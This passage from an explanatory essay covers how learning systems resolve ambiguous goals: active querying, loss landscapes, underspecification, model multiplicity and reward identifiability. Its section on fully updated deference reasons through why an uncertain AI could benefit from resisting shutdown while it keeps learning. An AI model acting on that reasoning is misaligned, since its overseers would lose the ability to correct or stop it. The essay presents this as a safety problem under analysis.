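The training data leave out the stakes, among other things. A system that ranks questions only by disagreement, as DivDis does, would ask about the wind, because its hypotheses split evenly on that question and almost all agree about brains.

One of Soares's suggestions is to study how people learn concepts from a few examples, a process Tenenbaum and co-authors described in 2011. A child who hears the word "horse" used for three different horses takes it to mean horses, and doesn't seriously consider "all animals" or "all horses except Clydesdales". If the word meant any animal, it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were horses, and the Clydesdale rule is an unlikely meaning for a common word.

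The same reasoning applies to the tank photographs. Tank type and brightness both predict every label, but the choice of photographs is also evidence about which rule was meant. An army that wanted to sort bright pictures from dim ones would have little reason to put a tank in every picture. A system that considered this would raise its probability for tank type before asking anyone, though it would need to know something about armies and photographers.

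Soares also suggests giving the system a model of its operators. A good enough model of people might already include the fact that they care more about brains than about breezes, and the difficulty would be getting the system to use that fact correctly. Language models learn a good deal about people's concerns from text, but this doesn't guarantee that they ask useful questions.

Some people can't judge the question they are asked. In the tank example, if the officer answers wrongly with probability e, his expected loss with a question is 5 + 100e, so asking is better than acting without asking only if e is below 0.25. An officer looking at a blank grey rectangle, or at two lists of network weights, may well be wrong more often than that. Asking him about a photograph of a real tank is much safer. DivDis can also show which part of an image each head relies on, so he can reject a head that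 relies on the sky.

A system can also allow for wrong answers when it learns from them. HyRe counts mistakes, so one bad label can't eliminate a good head. On one set of test questions, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe counted mistakes, but only to 62.3% when it used a loss that can grow without limit. Counting mistakes helps with occasional slips, but it won't help if the user misunderstands the question in the same way every time.

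### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, Alice's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty, known as *fully updated deference*, starts from this possibility.

Suppose an advanced system thinks that people have one of three goals, each with probability 1/3. It can score 10 on any goal it pursues, but it then scores 0 on the other two. People working alone would score 6 on their real goal. If the system had to choose now between guessing and letting people shut it down, it would accept shutdown, because guessing would score about 3.3 on average and shutdown would score 6. But it can also keep running, watch people until it knows their goal, and then pursue that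 goal for a score of 10. So it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain.

Making people's behaviour uninformative, so that the system can never finish learning, doesn't solve this. If what people do reveals nothing about their goal, the system has no reason to think they would pursue it well after a shutdown, and so no reason to defer to them.

Defenders of assistance games reply that if the real goal is one of the three, the system is right to resist, because people would get 10 instead of 6 by their own standard. They attribute the danger to a prior that leaves out the real goal, which would be a problem for any system that learns what people want.

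But people would most want a working off switch when the right goal is missing from those the AI considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that but not about whether anyone wants the paperclips. If people reached for the off switch, the AI could conclude only that they disliked the colour or were making a mistake.

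A more modest defence is that full updating may be a long way off. As long as people know things about their goals that a system can't easily learn otherwise, the system gains by asking them, and designers have time to find out what its prior left out. This protection weakens as the system becomes more confident. Alice's robot could tolerate a 30% error rate when it was 70% sure, but only 5% when it was 95% sure. If the prior is wrong, that confidence will be misplaced, and the system will stop listening to the people who could correct it.

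## Do equally good solutions differ in ways that matter?

Keeping several solutions, or asking people to choose between them, is wasted effort if the solutions nearly always behave alike. Training can end at an enormous number of parameter settings, but that number is a poor guide to how many kinds of behaviour are possible.

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape. Each setting of the parameters is a place on the map, and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training starts at a random place and moves downhill until it reaches a minimum, where no small step leads lower. For the tank classifier that computes αt + βb, the map's two coordinates are α and β. The height depends only on how far α + β is from 1, so the lowest ground is a level valley along the line α + β = 1. The tank-type rule (α = 1, β = 0) and the brightness rule (α = 0, β = 1) are two points in this valley.

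### Copies of the same function

Many minima are copies of each other. Take a network with one input x and a layer of two *tanh units*, each of which multiplies x by a weight and squashes the result to between −1 and 1. The network's output is

v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

Swapping the two units changes the order of the sum but not the total, which gives 2! = 2 equivalent orderings. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both w₁ and v₁ leaves the output unchanged, and the same is true of w₂ and v₂. That gives 2² = 4 equivalent choices of sign. Altogether, 2 × 4 = 8 parameter settings compute the same function, provided that the two units differ and both contribute to the output. A layer of n such units has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings, which for ten units is about 3.7 billion.

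Many modern networks use units without this sign symmetry, but reordering units alone produces a huge number of copies. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier, compared with at most about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

Higher loss between two minima doesn't show that they behave differently, because loss can also be higher between two copies of the same network. If you reverse every sign in the tanh network, the point halfway between the original and the copy has all its weights at 0, so it outputs 0 for every input.

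### Level paths between minima

In 2018, two groups independently looked for ways around the hills. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. They first examined the straight line between each pair. For one type of network, the error on a set of images with ten classes rose to 90% in the middle of the line, which is no better than guessing. They then searched for a detour:

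1. Join the two networks by a path with one bend, which starts at the midpoint of the straight line.
2. Pick a random point on the path and measure the loss there.
3. Move the bend slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeat.

This produced paths along which the training loss and the test error hardly changed. Researchers call this *mode connectivity*. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a different method, bending a chain of points between two networks until the loss along it was low. They connected ten minima for each of several types of network and found that the loss was essentially flat along the paths. They suggested thinking of minima as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss" instead of as the bottoms of separate valleys.

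Both groups found that these networks behave differently, so they are not all one solution. In the more modern types of network that Draxler and colleagues tested, the sets of test images that two networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a path with those of a network partway along it. When the second network was at least about 40% of the way along, the averaged predictions had as few errors as those from averaging the two end networks. Averaging a network with a copy of itself would not reduce errors, so the predictions must have changed along the path.

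The tank valley is a simpler case. Every solution along it meets the objective equally well, but the score for a US tank in sunshine rises from 0 at the tank-type rule to 1 at the brightness rule.

### Is there only one basin?

Some hills disappear if you renumber one network's units to match the other's. Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2021 that, after such renumbering, most networks that ordinary training finds lie in a single basin, with no hill on the straight line between any two. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested this. One of their methods keeps network A fixed and goes through network B layer by layer, putting its units in the order that makes their weights most like A's. The best order for one layer depends on the layers next to it, so the method repeats until nothing changes. The test is then the height of the *barrier* between them:

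barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

A and B are the two networks' weights, L is the loss, and λ runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between A and B, minus the average of the losses at A and B.

Renumbering completely removed the barrier for sufficiently wide versions of one type of network trained on the same ten-class images. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it removed only 67% of the barrier. Narrow networks also kept their barriers, although this may only mean that the method missed a suitable order. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed minima that no renumbering can connect. So if there is a single basin, it results from where training tends to go, since the landscape contains other minima.

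*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found that merging networks by this method reduced performance much more than originally reported, which makes the existence of a single basin seem less certain.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the two networks behave alike. Renumbering doesn't change a network's function, so two networks that gave different answers for a photograph before renumbering will still do so afterwards. A barrier of zero shows only that every blend of the two networks does well on familiar data, as every blend of the two tank rules does.

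Fort and colleagues avoid this confusion by using "mode" to mean a distinct function rather than a distinct setting of the weights. In their comparison, snapshots from a single training run mostly gave images the same labels. Networks from separate runs disagreed more, and the amount of disagreement was about the same for every pair.

Accuracy limits how much classifiers can disagree on familiar data. Wherever two classifiers give different labels, at least one is wrong, so two that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of examples, and two that are almost perfect can hardly disagree at all. They can disagree more on unfamiliar data, where either may be much less accurate.

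### Barriers and strategies

Two studies from 2022 linked barriers to the features that networks rely on. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied text classifiers made by *fine-tuning*, or further training an existing model on a particular task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The networks formed clusters, with barriers on the straight lines between clusters but not on those within a cluster. Researchers had generally expected no barriers between networks fine-tuned in similar ways. Tests designed to reveal how the classifiers reached their answers showed that the clusters corresponded to different strategies.

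Lubana and co-authors studied image classifiers and argued that two networks with a barrier between them rely on different mechanisms. This can hold only for barriers that remain after allowing for symmetries, because two networks that are identical up to a symmetry can also have a barrier between them. Such a remaining barrier is useful evidence that two networks may behave differently. The lack of a barrier doesn't show that they behave alike, because solutions can rely on different mechanisms without a barrier between them, as in the tank valley.

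The landscape also depends on the data used to draw it. For a single photograph of a US tank in sunshine, the squared error is β², so ground that was level on the training data now rises from 0 at the tank-type rule to 1 at the brightness rule. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a similar effect in real networks. Networks trained with different random seeds all had low loss on the familiar kind of image, but the landscape drawn with unfamiliar images differed greatly from one network to another. It was therefore highly uncertain how well any single network would recognise an image as unfamiliar.

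### The same training with different random seeds

The most direct way to find out whether tied solutions behave differently is to train several and test them. D'Amour and colleagues did this with the copies mentioned earlier, which differed only in their random seed. They used three kinds of *stress test*, which measure behaviour that ordinary tests don't:

| Stress test | Method | Example with tanks |
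|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compare accuracy across groups within ordinary test data | Sunny photographs and cloudy ones |
| Shifted | Use data that differ from the training data in a known way | Photographs from another month |
| Contrastive | Change one thing about an input and see whether the output changes as it should | The same US tank, with the picture brightened |

The contrastive test would reveal the tie, but the stratified test in the table would miss it because a brightness classifier labels all the sunny and cloudy photographs correctly.

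D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet. The copies classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, their accuracy was about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. In another experiment, copies of a network that detects eye disease did about equally well on retinal photographs from familiar types of camera, but their results varied more on photographs from a type that was missing from the training data.

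Pixelation makes the task harder for every copy, so some extra variation is unsurprising. A 2020 experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen isolates a particular strategy more clearly. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test sentences, every copy was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate.

They then tested the copies on sentence pairs that reveal reliance on the *lexical-overlap heuristic*, the assumption that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. This often works in ordinary data, but "the officer called the driver" doesn't imply "the driver called the officer". On pairs that swapped the subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across copies that were almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences.

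*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures a model's reliance on this shortcut by subtracting its accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails from its accuracy on cases where it works. For example, a model with 95% accuracy where the shortcut works and 15% where it fails scores 80 points. Larger models and longer training lowered the score. BERT is much smaller than current models, so its results shouldn't be used to estimate how often they make this mistake. Copies can still differ from each other after their average has improved, so those differences have to be measured separately.

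### An agent that ran past the coin

The coin game mentioned earlier is CoinRun, which Langosco and co-authors used in 2022 to study agents that learn the wrong goal. The agent controls a character that runs and jumps through levels full of obstacles. The researchers trained it with the coin at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, while still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

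The failure became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. Those levels broke the tie between "collect the coin" and "go right", just as a labelled photograph of a US tank in sunshine would for the army.

Comparing copies with different seeds might not have revealed this problem, because going right is as easy to learn as brightness and every copy might have learned it. The researchers found the problem because they thought to move the coin.

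Ordinary training can also fail to find many solutions that fit equally well. Teney and colleagues, who train models to rely on different features, tested three such models on whether a man in a photograph was wearing glasses. All three gave the same answer, as they did for most of the training and validation data, but relied on different parts of the image. Comparing models trained from different random seeds shows only how the solutions that training tends to find differ, so it can give only a lower limit on how much solutions across the whole near-optimal set disagree.

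### Disputes about prisoners and prices

Two studies from 2026 measured disagreement in predictions that people use to make decisions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Prison staff consider its ratings when they evaluate prisoners, and judges consider those evaluations when deciding on parole.

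The researchers collected data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, including whether each person returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They built simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They found 78 models with almost the same loss on the training data and similar differences in error rates between groups, such as men and women.

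All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test. For the rest, about 560 people, the prediction depended on which model the prison used. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, because in many of the cases where predictions varied, only a minority of the models differed from the rest. Most of the cases where predictions varied were close to the line between the two predictions.

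The models could have disagreed much more than this. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. For a given error rate, the total number of disagreements is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. Singh and Castillo use this to calculate the lowest possible agreement, which is about 54% for 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time. The real models agreed far more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they gave very different numbers of points for the same risk factors.

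The full set of near-optimal models may contain more disagreement than these 78 do. The researchers required every model to give a higher score for each adverse factor, and kept only models whose gap in error rates between groups was close to the smallest. They suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement. They also stopped each search after a fixed time.

They propose resolving disputes by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, so a person counts as likely to reoffend only if every model predicts it. The table compares this policy with the average result of ten models trained without the search for smaller gaps between groups. The last row shows the results of predicting that no one would reoffend, which was correct for 71% of the test group.

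| Policy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk from 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| Predict that nobody reoffends | 71% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for everyone else. It hardly differs between the first two rows, so the policy mainly exchanges one kind of error for another. It wrongly flags far fewer people but misses almost twice the share of reoffenders. Singh and Castillo defend this exchange with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns who should be harmed when predictions are uncertain. The gain in ordinary accuracy adds little support for the exchange, because predicting that nobody reoffends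 is just as accurate.

Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, found much more disagreement in forecasts. They trained 19 types of neural network on 11 data sets, including electricity demand, exchange rates and the weather, with ten random seeds and several settings for each type. They kept every model whose validation error was within 5% of the best. On average, at 80% of forecast steps, at least one of these models predicted a rise and another predicted a fall.

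Some predictions were split almost evenly. Of 173 near-optimal models for the price of Bitcoin, 75 predicted that it would rise over the following week and 98 that it would fall. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models predicted that the next peak would come in the evening and 167 the following morning. A power company would need to know which was right to decide when to have extra capacity ready.

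Equally accurate forecasts can disagree about direction because the usual measures of error ignore it. Suppose a price is 100 today and will still be 100 tomorrow. Forecasts of 101 and 99 are equally accurate, yet one predicts a rise and the other a fall. The size of the gap between two forecasts was also a poor predictor of whether they moved in the same direction. A designer who checks only how far apart the forecasts are could therefore miss a disagreement that affects what someone does.

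The 80% figure can overstate how much the models disagreed, because a step counts as disputed if even one model differs from the others. Adding models can therefore raise the share of disputed steps but never lower it. On average, about 20% of the models differed from the majority at each step, which is a better measure of their disagreement. The share of disputed steps also varied widely, from 47% for a set of US economic statistics to 100% for four other data sets, including Bitcoin.

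Unlike the tie between tank type and brightness, most of these disagreements are about outcomes that are hard to predict, such as next week's Bitcoin price or whether a particular prisoner will reoffend. These disagreements matter because the choice of model still affects the prisoner, but they don't measure how often a designer's goal is ambiguous.

### A test for whether two minima are different solutions

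Two minima are different solutions only if, for some input that could come up in use, the two networks' outputs would lead to different decisions and someone would care which decision resulted.

The eight settings of the tanh network fail this test, because they give the same output for every input. Two brightness classifiers with slightly different cutoffs may disagree on a blank grey picture, but the army never needs to classify one, so for its purposes they are the same solution. A tank-type classifier and a brightness classifier disagree on a picture of a US tank in sunshine, and the army cares about that answer.

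How much the difference matters depends on how often the solutions disagree on an input and how much harm a mistake would do. If 2% of the photographs in use show US tanks in sunshine, and a wrong label has a loss of 100, the brightness rule adds an average loss of 2 per photograph. If only one photograph in a million shows such a tank, the average is 0.0001, though it would be much higher if a mistake could start a war.

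The test can prove that two solutions differ, but it can't easily prove that they don't, because a sample may miss the inputs on which they disagree. If a kind of input makes up a share q of the data, a random sample of n inputs misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. The army's photographs from the original two days include none of the inputs that would reveal the difference, so q is 0 and no sample of them is large enough. Someone has to produce the missing inputs, for example by brightening a photograph or moving a coin.

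A designer who wants to choose one solution can use the test to see which choices can safely be arbitrary. A system can use any of eight identical tanh networks with the same result. BERT's results show that choosing by random seed can be very risky, even when ordinary accuracy barely varies. Stress-testing the solutions on the inputs that matter is a safer way to choose.

A probability distribution over networks should cover different functions, but it doesn't need to include every network that computes the same function. If an approximation finds only one of the eight tanh settings, its predictions are unaffected, because all eight predict the same thing. The system should also average the networks' predictions rather than their weights, because averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that outputs 0 for every input.

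A system that keeps a set needs a rule for how much disagreement is enough to withhold an answer. If RisCanvi answered only when all 78 models agreed, staff would have to assess about 30% of the prisoners without it, which might be manageable. A forecasting system with the same rule would give no direction at about 80% of the steps, which would make it almost useless. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a less strict rule on tasks that included classification by fine-tuned language models. Their rule sends a case to a person if the models' combined prediction is close to the dividing line or if small changes to the input would alter their predictions. With several models, far fewer errors went unchecked than with one, and the number of cases for people to review rose only moderately.

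A system can choose between its solutions by asking a person about an input on which the solutions disagree, but only if the person knows the right answer. An officer can identify a US tank in sunshine, but prison staff don't know whether a prisoner the models disagree about will reoffend. If asked to pick the correct model, they could only guess. They can say whether doubt should count in the prisoner's favour, so the system should ask them that instead.

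## Is there one intended goal for more data to single out?

When an officer labels a photograph of a US tank in sunshine, he breaks the tie between tank type and brightness, because the army meant one of them and the label shows which. But more data doesn't always show what people intended. They may have a goal that the available kind of data can't reveal, however much a system collects, or they may have no single goal.

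A goal is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Most results on identifiability concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

If a person cares about nothing, every outcome has a reward of 0, and whatever she does is optimal because nothing would score higher. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

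A designer can simply rule out zero, but other ties are harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if you add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. Φ is a *potential*, which gives each state any number you like, except that states where the task ends get 0. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*.

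Suppose Alice's robot can reach the gold straight across the grass or by a dirt path. The three states are the start, the path and the gold, with potentials of 5, −20 and 0, and γ is 0.9.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping adds | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to gold, across the grass | 6 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 1 |
| Start to path | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) − 5 = −23 | −23 |
| Path to gold | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 30 |

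Under the original reward, the path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the grass 6. Under the shaped reward, the path is worth −23 + 0.9 × 30 = 4 and the grass 1. Both totals fall by 5, the potential of the start, so the robot takes the path either way. The path's own potential cancels out because it subtracts 18 on the way in and adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 on the way out. But someone who read the shaped rewards might conclude that Alice hates the path.

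The 1999 paper also proved that, apart from multiplying every reward by a positive number, no other change is sure to be safe unless you know more about the environment.

### What each kind of data leaves tied

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards would remain tied after unlimited data of several kinds, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the table, a *noisily rational* person takes better actions more often than worse ones and rarely makes serious mistakes.

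| What the program learns from | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational person takes each action | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps each action's average reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs from the start | Potential shaping with the same potential for every starting state, and any change to moves that no run can reach |
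| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only changes to impossible moves |

Comparisons can reveal more when the rater sometimes makes mistakes. If Alice's chance of preferring a run rises smoothly with its lead in total reward, then preferring it 90% of the time indicates a bigger lead than preferring it 60% of the time. If she never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only the order of the runs. This advantage depends on the mistakes following the assumed pattern exactly, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely with real people.

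A tie is harmless if every reward in it leads to the same result. Alice doesn't need her robot to know whether the original or the shaped reward is the real one, because the robot takes the path under both. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general check. They group the rewards that would produce the same data, then see whether all the rewards in each group would also lead to the same outcome. If the aim is to find an optimal policy for the environment the data came from, almost every kind of data they studied passes, though error-free comparisons do not.

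### When the environment changes

Suppose a program watches Alice cross a stream. She can take a bridge, which is worth 3 to her, or stepping stones, where she slips half the time. Arriving dry by the stones is worth 10 and arriving wet is worth −2, so the stones are worth 4 on average and she usually takes them. A different Alice, who values arriving wet at 10 and dry at −2, would also average 4 on the stones. The program can't tell the two Alices apart by watching which route they take, and it doesn't need to, since the stones are the better route for both.

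Then it rains, and the chance of slipping rises to 60%. The stones are now worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 to the real Alice, who should switch to the bridge. They would be worth 5.2 to the Alice who likes getting wet, so a robot that had learned the wrong reward would send the real Alice over the stones.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the error can be as large as you like. For the stones, a reward of −476 for arriving dry and 484 for arriving wet also averages 4 before the rain, but it averages 100 afterwards. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any value you choose, some tied reward gives the action that average value in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that depends on where a move ends up, and this tie wouldn't arise if the reward depended only on the place and the action. Potential shaping remains harmless after the rain because it preserves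 the optimal policies in every environment.

Watching Alice in the rain would help the program, but watching her on more dry days would not. Asking her whether she would rather arrive wet or dry would also help, which is why comparisons of complete runs do better in the table than observations of her actions. Even those comparisons can't reveal the reward for moves that no run could include. If the training environment has no lava, for example, they leave the reward for lava undetermined. Inverse reward design handles this gap with caution.

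### Preferences between short clips

Developers often learn a reward from people's preferences between pairs of outputs, such as two answers from a language model or two short clips of a robot. They usually assume that people tend to prefer the output with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that preferences formed this way can leave the best policy undetermined, even with unlimited data.

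One of their examples is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, an error-free rater ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, so the rankings don't show whether the agent should take the gamble.

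Another example is an agent that loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 per step instead, so the agent will avoid the goal for as long as it can. But if both clips in a comparison have the same number of steps, their totals rise by the same amount and the preference doesn't change. The comparisons of fragments in the table avoid this problem because Skalse and colleagues allow the fragments to differ in length.

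Comparisons of single moves also provide no information about the discount factor. In the gold example, the path was worth 9 when γ was 0.9. If γ were 0.5, the path would be worth only 5, so the robot should cross the grass.

Knox and colleagues propose assuming instead that people judge clips by *regret*, the total amount by which the moves in a clip fall short of the best ones available. Crossing the grass has a regret of 9 − 6 = 3, and taking the path has a regret of 0. Clips with only optimal moves have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips people rank highest show which moves are optimal. With unlimited comparisons, any reward that fits them leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward.

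Some evidence suggests that people do judge this way. Most people would surely prefer a clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape to a clip of a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit. The second clip has the higher partial return, though, because nothing bad has happened yet. When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a simple delivery game, the regret model predicted those preferences better than partial return did, and it led to better policies.

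However, raters have to recognise good moves, which is hard in tasks they couldn't do well themselves. The proof also covers only the environment where the comparisons took place, so Alice's robot could still go wrong after the rain.

### Rational or anti-rational?

All these results assume that the program has a correct model of how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. The program observes only the resulting policy, p(R).

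For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as p would treat its negative: −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R)

An Alice who wants gold and plans well behaves exactly like an Alice who hates gold and reliably picks the worst option by her own standard. More observations won't distinguish them, because both combinations of goal and planning predict the same actions in every environment. Asking Alice doesn't obviously help either, because her answer is another action, and the Alice who hates gold would also say she loves it.

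The best outcome under R is the worst under −R, so a robot that optimizes the wrong reward does as badly as possible. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 0 and −10 under R. A robot that can't rule out either reward might choose the middle outcome to be safe, but it then loses 10 compared with the best outcome, whichever reward is correct. This is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

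Preferring simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them, breaks many ties of this kind but not this one. A program that looks for the lowest score is about as short as one that looks for the highest, and a list of rewards with all the signs reversed is as long as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe some absurd pairs that are very simple given a description of the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner produces whatever she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 otherwise. They argue that a realistic pair would be longer because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For instance, it would have to record how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

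This last step is open to objection. A realistic pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer because they have to include it. The same reasoning would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, since a "law" that lists everything that happened could describe any history of the universe, but few would accept that conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann present the step as a conjecture. Even if the realistic pair is the simplest, the anti-rational pair is about as simple, so the first objection doesn't rule it out. Physicists can also often settle for correct predictions, which all of these pairs provide, but a robot meant to help Alice needs R by itself.

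A better reply is that people work out each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out the anti-rational Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

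Any such assumption will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard models ignore well-known habits, such as how people treat risk and discount the future. They doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model, so it matters how much an inaccurate one distorts the result. They cite an empirical study by Chan and co-authors in which inaccurate models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors. A designer can therefore work with an imperfect model of Alice, as long as the designer states which model was used.

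### Options that are neither better nor equal

Even a perfect model of Alice's planning can't reveal a preference she doesn't have. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture.

The usual way to recognise such a case is the *small-improvement test*. Suppose you prefer neither city, and then the price of Lisbon drops by €10. If the two had been exactly equal, the discount would make Lisbon better, just as one cent off would decide between two identical tins of soup. If you still have no preference, the cities weren't equal. Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, would surely have been just as torn if he had learned that he could contribute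 slightly more to the fight.

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify these cases. Many of them weight their objectives and combine them into a single score. Any two scores are either equal or unequal, so the agent can't represent a third relation between the options. Suppose Lisbon scores 9 for cost and 6 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 6 and 9. With equal weights, both average 7.5. If Lisbon's score for cost rises to 9.2, its average becomes 7.6 and the agent books Lisbon.

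Other systems use *Pareto optimisation*, which lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Both cities would be on the list, but so would options that nobody would hesitate between, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake. The list would also include two baskets of fruit that a shopper values exactly equally. An even split in an agent's probabilities doesn't identify incommensurability either, because it can also come from ignorance or indifference.

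He concedes that language models can produce text calling a choice hard, but regards this as playing the part of someone who is choosing. He thinks training a model to label such cases is possible in theory but impractical. His reasons are that records of what people chose don't show whether they had a preference, and that few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference.

### An ensemble of weights

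Wang's proposed remedy resembles the system that answers only where its members agree. The agent contains several reward models with slightly different weights, and it prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher. The proposal builds on a theory by the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

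Suppose one model gives architecture a weight of 0.45 and the other 0.55, with the rest going to cost.

| Lisbon's score for cost | Lisbon and Barcelona, architecture weight 0.45 | Lisbon and Barcelona, architecture weight 0.55 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.65 and 7.35 | 7.35 and 7.65 | Hard choice |
| 9.2 | 7.76 and 7.35 | 7.44 and 7.65 | Still a hard choice |
| 10 | 8.20 and 7.35 | 7.80 and 7.65 | Prefers Lisbon |

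The ensemble passes the small-improvement test, since making the Lisbon option cheaper settles the choice only if the price drops a lot. Wang proposed the ensemble but didn't build it.

Both weights are permissible, so if the traveller picks Lisbon on a whim, her choice is no evidence of what she will want on her next holiday. A KWIK learner would ask which city she wants and discard the model that got it wrong, which would be a mistake here.

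The ensemble depends on a well-chosen range of weights, and someone has to decide that 0.45 and 0.55 are permissible while 0.3 is not. If the range is too wide, the agent will report hard choices where the traveller has a clear preference. The agent will also misread a traveller who is indifferent between the cities, because these two models can both rate the cities equal only if the cities match on cost and on architecture.

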